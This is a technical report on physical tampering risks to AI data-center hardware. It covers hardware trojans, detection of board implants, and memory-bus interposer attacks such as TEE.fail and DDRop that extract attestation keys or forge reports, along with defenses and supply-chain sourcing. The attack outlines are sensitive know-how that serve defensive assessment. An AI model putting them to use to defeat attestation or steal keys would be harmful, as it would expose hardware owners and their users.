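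To use this trojan, an attacker must be the device's designer or foundry, or work with one of them. The device also needs a Wi-Fi transmitter, which a data center GPU doesn't have. Even if the GPU had one, sending a 500-gigabyte model would take about five years. The trojan could realistically be used to steal a small model from a camera or phone, but it is a very poor way to steal a leading model.

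An attacker who could alter a GPU would probably have better options than any of these. A GPU contains small control processors, including the one that signs its attestations. Disabling a privilege check in one of these processors, as Dorschel and colleagues did in Ibex, could allow an ordinary software attack, and the trojan wouldn't need to recognize a neural network.

### Whether anyone has found one in a commercial chip

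No one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial chip. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none had been reported in practice, and no undisputed case has appeared since. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone compares finished chips with their layouts, and a company that found a trojan might not announce it.

The closest case is a dispute from 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of the London firm Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel with military and civilian uses. They extracted a secret key by measuring the chip's power use, and the key unlocked undocumented functions through the chip's debugging port. They said someone with this key could read or change a design that the chip's owner believed was locked.

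Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature to let someone bypass a customer's security. It said the chip had an internal function for factory testing, which the company disabled before shipping. Some news reports blamed China, but the researchers had presented no evidence of that. The security researcher Robert Graham thought the function was most likely a debugging feature, which many chips have.

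Amgain and colleagues nevertheless list military-grade FPGAs among the places with documented silicon backdoors, apparently with this case in mind. The hidden access seems to have been real, but nobody has shown that anyone put it there maliciously, so it doesn't count as a confirmed trojan. The case still matters for detection because the function was apparently part of Actel's own design, so comparing the chip with its layout, as was done in Bochum, would not have revealed it.

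## Whether tampering can be found in dense GPU servers and switches

An implant on a circuit board is far larger than a trojan inside a chip, so it should be easier to find. In a GPU rack, though, an inspector first has to reach the board and know what it should look like. Researchers have had good results on small boards, on a PC motherboard and on an ordinary server, but apparently nobody has published a similar test on a GPU server.

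### What the inspector has to look at

According to NVIDIA, a Vera Rubin rack contains 1.3 million components, nearly 1,300 of them chips. Most of the others are presumably small parts such as resistors and capacitors, so an implant disguised as a resistor, like the one Hudson had in mind, would be surrounded by many similar parts.

The rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray contains two GPU boards with 17,000 components each, a midplane and a BlueField-4 module. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* also lists four network boards per compute tray. Counting one board per switch tray, the total is at least 153 boards. Four cartridges at the back hold the 5,000 copper cables that link the trays. One cold plate spans each GPU board, so the rack must have at least 36, plus more for the switches and front modules.

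An inspector who opens a tray therefore sees mostly metal and few components. Cold plates hide the GPU boards. Even on a bare board, the chips' packages cover the silicon, and the board's outer layers cover the tracks inside.

Fast Company Middle East compared the inside of NVIDIA's previous tray to a rat's nest of cables. The Vera Rubin tray has only two cables, so an extra cable or a stray adapter would stand out. But many of the connections have moved into the midplane, where an inspector would need X-rays to see a rerouted track.

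Switches are somewhat easier to check. The owner can remove one of the rack's switch trays while the other machines keep running, so an inspection takes up little computing time. However, a dishonest technician could swap a tray the same way. Plug-in optical transceivers are small enough to pull out and X-ray separately. NVIDIA's largest new Ethernet switch, with 512 ports, has its optics built in, so an inspector has to open the switch to see them.

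### Cameras and X-rays

The simplest method is to compare a board, by eye or with a camera, with a golden reference, which is a board known to be untampered. Electronics factories already photograph boards to find missing or crooked parts, and the same pictures can reveal extra parts. The best time to take them is before the factory attaches the cold plate. Apple, for example, photographs its servers' components during manufacturing.

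A camera can't see under a chip or between the layers of a board, and a tampered part that looks right will pass visual inspection. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one component in 10,000, someone would have to examine about 61 clean components across a rack's 36 GPU boards.

X-rays can show parts under a chip and tracks inside a board. The NSA used them to find the bugs in the Moscow typewriters. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional one, which helps separate the board's layers. A simple X-ray image of a board takes minutes, while a detailed CT scan can take hours.

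Cold plates also obstruct X-ray inspection. One centimeter of copper lets through less than 2% of X-rays at 100 kiloelectronvolts, around the energy used to inspect circuit boards. Higher-energy X-rays get through more easily but show less contrast between small parts. If a detector 4,000 pixels wide images a 40-centimeter board all at once, each pixel covers 0.1 millimeters, about the width of a fine track, so the inspector would have to image the board in sections to see a small change to a track.

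### Impedance tests on boards

Electrical tests can find an implant that is hidden from view. The regulators, copper planes and capacitors that bring power to a board's chips form its power delivery network. The network's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency in a pattern that depends on the parts connected to it. An implant that draws power from this network changes the pattern.

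To measure impedance, a vector network analyzer sends signals of many frequencies into the board. One approach, which *Parasitic Circus* (2024) uses, is to record how much of each signal the board reflects:

$$S_{11} = \frac{Z - Z_0}{Z + Z_0}$$

Here *Z* is the board's impedance and *Z*₀ is the cable's, typically 50 ohms. Adding a 1-ohm resistor to a power line can help a spy infer secrets from a chip's power use. If the line's impedance was 0.2 ohms, the resistor reduces the reflected signal from 99.2% to 95.3% of the strength of the signal sent.

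Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, tested a more elaborate version on several kinds of board, all switched off. They measured each board at several points, at frequencies from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz, and compared the whole curves with those of clean boards. They flagged a board if its curves differed from the clean ones by more than clean boards normally differ from one another.

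The method detected the same model of microcontroller that Elkins had soldered into a Cisco firewall. It also distinguished five small computer boards, each containing three implants, from five clean ones, and three counterfeit Intel network cards from three genuine ones. It identified the counterfeit cards even while they were plugged into a PC motherboard, which suggests buyers could test some parts without removing them.

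The largest board in the study was that kind of PC motherboard, with six layers and hundreds of components. Zhu and colleagues bought seven from two production lines and treated one line's boards as counterfeit. The test separated the two groups perfectly, and the researchers traced the difference to a single transistor. This shows that the test is very sensitive, but both versions were legitimate, so a buyer whose golden reference came from one line would have rejected every board from the other.

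Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with a programmable-chip board. Two genuine boards with chips made in different weeks differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled chip. They recommend collecting references from several batches, which works if the buyer can get clean samples of each.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who hides an implant beside the capacitors that steady a board's voltage. Unless the probe was at the implant itself, measuring at a single point was at most 52.3% accurate, little better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant was much more accurate, but accuracy fell when they doubled the number of capacitors. A GPU board probably has far more capacitors than their simulated board.

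A tester also needs access to many points on the board. When the power is off, each voltage regulator isolates the parts behind it, so a probe at the main power connector can't sense most of them. The PC motherboard had more than 30 of these isolated sections. On a GPU board, many of the contact points may be under the cold plate.

The test can miss an implant that doesn't use the board's power supply. Zhu and colleagues knew of no reported attack that took its power from data signals, but Hudson's implant did. The implant that Granier and colleagues put in a network cable needs no power supply. Measuring the impedance of the data lines might reveal such implants. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) cites work that used this approach to detect someone probing a board. This is difficult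 to do on a GPU server because it has so many data lines.

*Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) extends impedance tests to individual chips, whose silicon and packaging also affect the power network. *Parasitic Circus* examines whether a simulated board could replace the clean unit. A simulation would help a buyer who doesn't trust any of the units on sale, but creating one requires detailed knowledge of the board's design.

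### Radio waves inside the case

In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) monitored a whole server at once with two antennas inside its metal case. One antenna sends radio signals, which bounce around the case before they reach the other. A foreign object changes the waves' paths and therefore the strength of the received signal.

The system measures 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. If *a* is the signal's current strength at one frequency and *b* is its strength in an earlier reference measurement, the difference is

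$$d = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. Dividing by *a*² + *b*² keeps the strongest frequencies from dominating the average.

A robot tested the detection system by lowering metal needles through holes in the lid, imitating an attempt to tap a circuit. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters inside.

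The researchers then tested the system on a running Dell PowerEdge 2850, a standard 19-inch rack server. Its fans and changing temperature disturbed the signals, so the researchers first took 300 measurements of the untouched server and dropped the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. For ten days, they varied the processors' workload while the robot inserted a 1-millimeter needle to a depth of 40 millimeters. With the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

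This is good evidence that the method can work in a real server, but the needle could reach 170 positions, and the 117 used were all in the area that the radio waves covered well. Waves are also weak close to metal walls, so the underside of the motherboard would probably be a blind spot. The researchers chose the threshold from the same ten days of data, so the absence of false alarms doesn't predict how often they would occur in other servers.

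In 2025, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tried to fix three weaknesses in the original system. It occupied 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which could break radio rules. Moving fans could cause false alarms. An attacker who learned the reference measurement might also transmit a signal that canceled out the effect of the intrusion. They added a reconfigurable surface, a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch between two states to change how radio waves travel inside the case.

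They tested a desktop computer, not a server, with a needle 0.3 millimeters thick at 250 positions. With the full 7 gigahertz, the system missed none of the insertions. With only 20 megahertz and the panel in a fixed state, it missed 77.2% in one test. Adjusting the panel improved this considerably, and it also helped with the fan:

| Panel and fan, 20 megahertz | Clean readings that caused an alarm | Needles missed |
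|---|---|---|
| Random settings, fan off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random settings, fan on | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random settings, fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77.0% |
| Adjusted settings, fan on | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Adjusted settings, fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 22.8% |

An attacker's canceling signal was much less effective when the panel's settings were secret. At the best frequencies, fewer than 10% of the simulated attacks escaped detection.

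A Vera Rubin tray has no fans, which removes one of the main sources of noise in these tests. But the cold plates would keep radio waves out of many places where someone might hide an implant. The method also detects only changes made after the reference measurement, so the system treats an implant already in the server at that point as normal.

### Power use, inventories and ordinary tests

An owner could also try to detect an implant by the power it uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, a Vera Rubin rack can easily draw more than 200 kilowatts. An implant that uses a tenth of a watt would add less than one part in two million, which is too little to detect by measuring the whole rack. Measuring a single board with its GPUs off would work better, provided that the power draw of clean boards normally differs by less than the implant uses.

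A component inventory, such as the one Dell signs for its servers, is quick and can cover every machine, but it misses added parts that don't report an identifier.

Passing ordinary acceptance tests is weak evidence that a server contains no added parts. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid malicious circuits made of small, common parts in 14 sensors. Before the researchers triggered the circuits, the sensors' drift, noise and response time differed from normal by less than 5% on average. A server that runs its test programs correctly could contain a similar implant.

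The table compares the methods for an assembled server. Except for the radio measurement, the times are rough estimates.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Time | Disassembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye or camera | Extra, missing or wrong parts on the surface | Hidden parts and lookalikes | Minutes per exposed board | Lid and cold plates |
| X-ray or CT | Parts under chips, changed tracks | Small changes, anything behind thick metal | Minutes to hours per board | Usually the cold plates |
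| Impedance | Parts connected to the power network | Parts with no power connection | Minutes per board | Enough to reach the contact points |
| Radio | Objects that enter a monitored case | Earlier implants and blind spots | A few seconds per check | None once the antennas are in |
| Power use | Implants that use a lot of power | Small or inactive implants | Minutes | None for the whole server |
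| Inventory | Swapped or missing parts that report an identity | Parts that report nothing | Minutes | None |

### How many servers to check

Nobody will X-ray every board in a large cluster, so an owner has to decide how many machines to sample. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet has implants, and inspection always recognizes one, the chance that a random sample of *n* servers includes at least one of them is

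$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If someone has altered 1% of the servers, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If someone has altered one server in a fleet of 10,000, checking 300 gives only a 3% chance of finding it, and the owner would have to check 9,500 to raise that to 95%.

These figures are lower in practice because inspection is never perfect. If inspectors recognize 80% of the implants in the units they examine, the 95% chance in the first example falls to 91%. The drop is small because the sample is likely to include more than one tampered unit. But if the method can't detect that kind of implant at all, inspecting more units doesn't help.

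Running a quick test on every machine avoids the sampling problem but produces false alarms. A test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags 100 of every 100,000 clean servers. If ten other servers contain implants and the test catches them all, only one in 11 flagged machines has an implant, and staff have to take all 110 apart to find the ten. After a few dozen false alarms, they may stop looking carefully.

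The published studies are too small to show that any method has a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. If a test flags none of five clean boards, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean boards with no false alarms.

Continuous monitoring needs an even lower false-alarm rate because it repeats the test so many times. The 2021 radio system averaged ten 250-millisecond measurements per check, so it could run about 35,000 checks a day. With 1,000 servers and one false alarm per million checks, the owner would get about 35 false alarms a day, which would make the system unusable if it erased its keys after each alarm.

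An owner can improve the odds of finding tampering by choosing which boards to inspect. The module with the BMC is an obvious choice, and a Vera Rubin rack has one in each of its 18 compute trays. Checking those 18 boards is much more realistic than checking all 153. It would miss an implant elsewhere, but an implant there would be less useful to the attacker. Large cloud companies that design their own management modules already have the drawings for them.

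### Practical obstacles

A golden reference goes out of date quickly. NVIDIA shipped a new rack system in 2024, another in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. ServeTheHome saw a prototype of a later design in which a midplane with 72 connectors replaces the cable cartridges. Inspectors must collect new images and measurements after each redesign, and sometimes after smaller revisions between generations.

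Legitimate part substitutions make tampering harder to find. Vera Rubin machines come from hundreds of factories, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists more than two dozen companies that supply the systems or their storage and software. Two untampered servers can have capacitors from different suppliers or different versions of a power chip. An inspector therefore needs a list of every approved part, which the manufacturer has to keep up to date.

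Most buyers don't have the board's design files either. NVIDIA gave its Blackwell rack design to the Open Compute Project, but a rack design doesn't show where each track runs inside a GPU board. A buyer can instead compare several units, but this fails if someone altered the whole batch, as happened with the pagers in Lebanon.

Removing a cold plate is also risky. The technician has to avoid spilling coolant and replace the material that carries heat from the chips to the plate. A mistake could damage a GPU or make it overheat. Removing the plate may also void the warranty unless the buyer has negotiated a right to inspect.

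Buyers also want to use the machines immediately. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that a rack is switched on only 47 minutes after the truck arrives. If one team needed two hours to open, check and close each compute tray, a rack's 18 trays would take 36 hours. Buyers might accept that delay for one rack in a hundred, but they are unlikely to accept it for every rack.

### Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

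It would be easier to inspect the server once, before the cold plates go on, and then make sure nobody opens it. Someone at the factory compares the boards with the design and seals the tray, and on delivery the buyer only has to confirm that the seal is intact.

Sealing the equipment works only if the seal is hard to copy and the receiving staff know what it should look like. The factory should send photographs and serial numbers separately from the shipment, or an interceptor could replace both the seal and the paperwork. Anti-tampering tape on GPU boxes evidently did little to deter smugglers, who put new tape over it. The NSA's sealed shipment to Moscow is a better model.

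An enclosure with sensors can react during an attack, usually by erasing its keys, whereas a seal only leaves evidence to find later. Staat and colleagues describe two such enclosures for small, high-security devices. An Amazon appliance that stores encryption keys has a metal case with a switch that erases the keys when someone removes the cover. An IBM security card is wrapped in a conductive mesh, so even a small hole can set off the alarm. The mesh gives better protection, but nobody can open it for a repair and close it again. It is also difficult to manufacture, and extending it to a whole server would be harder still.

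Anti-tamper radio is promising here because the owner can take a new reference measurement after a repair. To protect a server in transit, the manufacturer would install the system and take the first reference at the factory, and a battery would power it during shipping. If the battery failed, the buyer would have to treat the server as tampered with. Staat and colleagues did not test their system in the cold, humidity and vibration of shipping, any of which could cause a false alarm.

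No established product solves the problem of physical tampering for AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Even a perfect enclosure would not prevent tampering by the factory that seals it.

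### What inspection can catch today

A buyer who opens a sample of trays should be able to find crude additions, such as a location tracker, an unexpected adapter or an extra board. An inventory and a few spot checks should also reveal many swapped or counterfeit network cards, drives and transceivers. Most AI companies can afford these checks, which cover the kinds of tampering a buyer is most likely to encounter.

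A chip-sized implant on an exposed board is harder to find, but a specialist could find one with X-ray equipment, a clean unit for comparison and several hours. A company with very sensitive models could reasonably inspect its management modules and a few network cards from each delivery this way. It would probably detect an attack on a whole batch if the clean unit came from a different source.

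Inspection is unlikely to find a part that imitates a genuine component under a cold plate, a rerouted track deep inside a 32-layer board, or a single altered server among thousands. A capable state would probably choose alterations like these. A careful factory could still catch some of them by imaging every board before covering it and keeping the images, which is much cheaper than having the buyer uncover the board later.

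## Whether attestation notices altered hardware

When nobody can open every tray, the machines' own signed attestation reports can help reveal tampering, but only indirectly, because a part that only intercepts data changes neither a device's identity nor its firmware. A genuine GPU on a board with a rerouted track still holds its own key and runs NVIDIA's approved firmware, so its report is unchanged.

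An implant that changes firmware can be easier to catch, depending on where the measurement happens. If a root of trust inside the processor hashes the code the processor receives, an implant that alters the code on its way from the flash chip will cause a wrong hash.

Some added parts can also be used to attack the keys that attestation reports depend on. Researchers have shown this on servers that use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data in an encrypted area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with others. Customers check a signed report from the processor before sending their data.

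### Membuster

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues placed an interposer between a memory module and its socket in a machine with SGX. The processor encrypted the data but not the memory addresses. A spell checker looks in different places for different words, so the sequence of addresses can reveal a text. The team tested the attack, called Membuster, on a spell checker and on Memcached, a program that stores data for quick retrieval. They recovered most of the sensitive data from a single run of the attacked program.

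One analyzer that could record the signals cost $170,000, and others rented for $6,500 to $8,000 a month, so companies that relied on TEEs could argue that only a well-equipped laboratory would attempt such an attack.

### Why repeated encryption leaks

The version of SGX that Lee and colleagues attacked could detect altered or outdated data, because it tracked the version of each protected block. This bookkeeping was one reason the protected area was small, at most 93.5 megabytes for programs. Cloud customers wanted to protect far more, and Intel's server processors now support up to a terabyte. To get there, Intel gave up the version tracking and adopted a simpler form of encryption:

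$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

Here *P* is the original data, *a* is its memory address, *K* is the secret key and *C* is the encrypted result. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same result under a given key (Intel, 2026). Someone who watches the memory for long enough can build a dictionary of these results.

If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a fixed address, an observer sees only two encrypted values there. Once the observer learns which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key. A fresh random value in each write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store that value too. Intel suggests that programmers add such values to their most sensitive data themselves.

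### From BadRAM to DDRop

The first of the newer attacks, BadRAM, needed no interposer. A memory module misreports its size, so two addresses lead to the same physical location and an attacker can reach protected data through the second one. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) put the cost at about $10 and broke SEV-SNP's attestation after accessing the module once. Someone handling a shipment could have that much access. Intel and AMD systems now check for duplicate addresses at startup.

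Battering RAM, published in 2025 by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, gets around that check with an interposer that behaves normally at startup and creates the duplicate addresses later. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros and extracted sensitive information from Intel and AMD servers.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. It used the dictionary method to extract an SGX attestation key. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

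The WireTap team then moved to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and secondhand analyzers. It could observe only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel.

They then watched an Intel processor sign a report. The signing program splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. With four-bit pieces, for example, a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups in a 16-entry table. By matching repeated encrypted values, the researchers could tell which entry the program looked up each time. They recovered Intel's attestation key for that machine from a single signature.

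The latest attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), uses an interposer that makes the memory discard a write without the processor detecting it. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

| Attack | What the added part does | Cost | Processors | What the researchers got |
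|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster, 2019 | Records memory addresses | $170,000 to buy an analyzer | Intel with SGX | Data from two programs |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Records encrypted data | Up to about $1,000 | Intel Xeon with DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
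| DDRop, 2026 | Discards writes | Described as low | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Forged TDX reports |

These results are strong evidence that an added part can defeat attestation, but the part alone was not enough. TEE.fail also required a modified operating system, and The Hacker News notes that DDRop needs control of the server. A courier who planted an interposer would still need a way into the software after delivery. The earlier DDR5 equipment was also bulky and slowed the memory, which an owner might notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues avoided both problems with a small board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

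### How a stolen key makes a false report pass

Intel certifies a key for each machine. The machine uses that key to certify a second key, which signs its reports. Once Chuang and colleagues had the first key, they could create their own second key and sign any report. A customer who traced the signatures back to Intel would find every one valid. The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, so the customer would have no reason to suspect an old flaw.

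An interceptor could exploit this without leaving anything in the server for inspectors to find. While holding the shipment, the interceptor could insert an interposer, run modified software, extract the key, remove the interposer and send the server on. Nobody has publicly documented such a case, and the interceptor would still have to divert a customer's connection to a false machine.

Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone.

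### A GPU report from another machine

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered the challenge, but not which server contains it. Customers normally rely on the protected virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is in the same server. The researchers could use a forged Intel report to present another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

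They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a development kit from Phala Network. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check while running without TEE protection, so the operator could have read everything users typed. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this if the attacker can forward it to the other computer and return the answer.

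TEE.fail broke the link between an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report and the server around it, but the GPU's own protections held. A news account included in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. The GPU's memory is also harder to attack this way because it is inside the GPU package. The researchers tested Intel and AMD processors, not the NVIDIA CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, but many other AI servers combine NVIDIA GPUs with Intel or AMD CPUs.

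### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel acknowledges in its technical paper that its memory protection offers only partial secrecy against a physical attacker and no defense against the replay of old data. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a processor update can't change the encryption circuit in chips already sold.

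This position is reasonable for a server that stays in a guarded building. The makers designed TEEs mainly to stop hostile software, including software run by a cloud company's own administrators, and they leave physical security to the data center. But a server lacks that protection in a factory, a warehouse or a truck, and its processor may already contain the attestation key by then. According to KU Leuven, access could come from maintenance staff or from government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed.

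The Trusted Computing Group, the industry group that writes the TPM standard, argues in *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) that designers should expect a determined attacker to get hold of a device somewhere along its complicated route to the buyer.

### Repairs

That guidance, a draft from May 2026, covers interposers between a processor and its TPM. An interposer can discard the true firmware measurements and send the TPM false ones. It can also divert the true measurements to a second TPM, so the processor receives normal replies and does not detect the diversion. On some boards, a programmable chip already sits on this connection, and an attacker who took it over remotely could do the same.

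The proposed repair uses a root of trust inside the processor's package to measure the first firmware that runs. That firmware then sets up an authenticated connection to the TPM and records the TPM's public key. A remote verifier can check that the processor is connected to the right TPM and running the expected firmware. The draft excludes attacks that open a chip's package, and it doesn't fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits.

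A real fix for memory requires new processors. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two options. One is stronger encryption, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is to build memory into the processor's package, which limits its capacity and prevents later expansion.

Most proposals therefore try to establish who has the machine. Flashbots, a company that runs cryptocurrency services in TEEs, points out in *Mind the Gap* that an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud data center or a garage. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds an endorsement from the organization that runs the machine. The organization reads the processor's unique ID from evidence signed by the chipmaker, then issues a certificate stating that the processor belongs to it. A customer performs the usual attestation and also checks that the processor's ID matches the one in the certificate.

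If an attacker forges a report with a key stolen from a machine outside the organization, the report carries that machine's ID, which the organization never endorsed. The organization can also withdraw an endorsement without waiting for the chipmaker. The extra check for an endorsement took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, and the prototype also supports AMD and Arm.

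However, TEE Anchor doesn't protect against tampering before delivery. Sakurai excludes supply-chain compromise and makes the organization responsible for where it buys its hardware. An operator could honestly endorse a server that arrived with an interposer inside, or one whose key an interceptor had already copied. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's attestation data at deployment and leaves resettable IDs for future work.

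Intel's own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, may handle a stolen key better. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that ties an Intel machine to a named owner. According to Flashbots, the machine creates the ID for this statement when it first starts, and a factory reset replaces that ID. If a buyer reset each server on arrival and endorsed only the new ID, a key copied in transit would be much less useful. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a program that extracts the IDs.

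The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a group of organizations that keeps a shared register of machines. Sakurai reports that registering a machine can involve members seeing it in person and fitting tamper-evident radio tags. This is slower and more expensive than relying on a certificate, but it is the only one of these schemes in which someone might notice an extra part.

### Tampering that attestation catches

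Attestation is good at detecting swaps of components that have their own keys. If someone replaces a network card or drive, the new one can't sign with the old one's key, so the verifier can reject it before it handles any data. Cables, power supplies and most memory modules have no such key, so a substitute can copy the identity the original reported.

Attestation also detects altered firmware if the root of trust measures everything an attacker could change and the verifier has the correct values to compare against. The verifier can reject an outdated version with a known flaw, even though the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid.

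Cloned devices fail attestation because they lack the original's private key. If someone extracts a key, as in TEE.fail, every clone that uses it has the same identity. An owner who records where each device is installed could then notice the same identity in use at two locations.

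## Whether banning vendors or moving assembly lowers the risk

Attestation gives little protection against a dishonest factory, so governments also try to control which companies make the hardware and where. Most final assembly of servers for the American market has left China, but many of their parts still come from there. Nobody has published data showing whether tampering has become rarer as a result.

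### Where AI servers come from

A few companies dominate almost every stage of production. The table's estimate for all servers is from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. The AI server estimate is from an interview with Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, covered in iFeng's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026). The transceiver estimate is from Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026). The other rows are rougher industry estimates.

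| Stage | Main companies | Main locations | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC makes roughly 90% |
| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan | TSMC does most of it |
| Stacked memory for GPUs | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | These three make nearly all of it |
| Circuit boards of all kinds | Many | China, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | China makes about half, the United States about 4% |
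| Assembly of all servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec, Mitac | Taiwan, Mexico, United States, others | These six were expected to ship 82.6% in early 2025 |
| Assembly of AI servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Foxconn has about 40% |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink | China, Thailand | Chinese companies ship about two-thirds |

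New factories don't always shorten a chip's route. In October 2025, NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell GPUs made in Arizona, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which added a trip across the Pacific.

The change in assembly is much larger. China supplied 60.4% of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017. In the first half of 2026 it supplied 2%, while Taiwan supplied 36% and Mexico 34.5%, according to a bank's figures in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. The United States still imports more than 95% of its servers, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic manufacturing.

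Mexico exported $82.9 billion worth of servers in the first half of 2026, and S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026) shows that nearly all of its server exports go to the United States. In the same six months, Mexico imported $28.4 billion worth of servers from Taiwan, about a third of the value of its exports, so some of the servers it exported were probably close to complete when they arrived. The companies making servers in Mexico are also largely the same as those in Taiwan. In Mexico, Foxconn is building what it calls the world's largest plant for GB200 assemblies, according to The Diplomat (2025), and Inventec plans to invest $450 million in Ciudad Juárez.

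Eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion in factory deals and investment plans in Texas since January 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*). Foxconn is expanding a Houston plant for Apple's AI servers and expects to finish in early 2027 (The Real Deal, 2026, *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston*). It aims to reach 2,000 AI racks a week in the United States (Outlook Business, *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity*).

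Security was probably not the main reason for these choices. In April 2025, DIGITIMES expected Mexico to gain from tariff-free access to the American market, and assembly in the United States to shrink because tariffs would raise its cost.

### The Chinese parts that remain

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, warns that AI data centers still depend on some components made in China. Someone could tamper with these parts, or China could stop supplying them. The report recommends that governments first map these dependencies and then move production to more trusted places, but it cautions that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable to tampering.

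The mapping is necessary because nobody seems to have a full list. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that boards and racks have so many components that their supply chain is much harder to trace than that of the chips.

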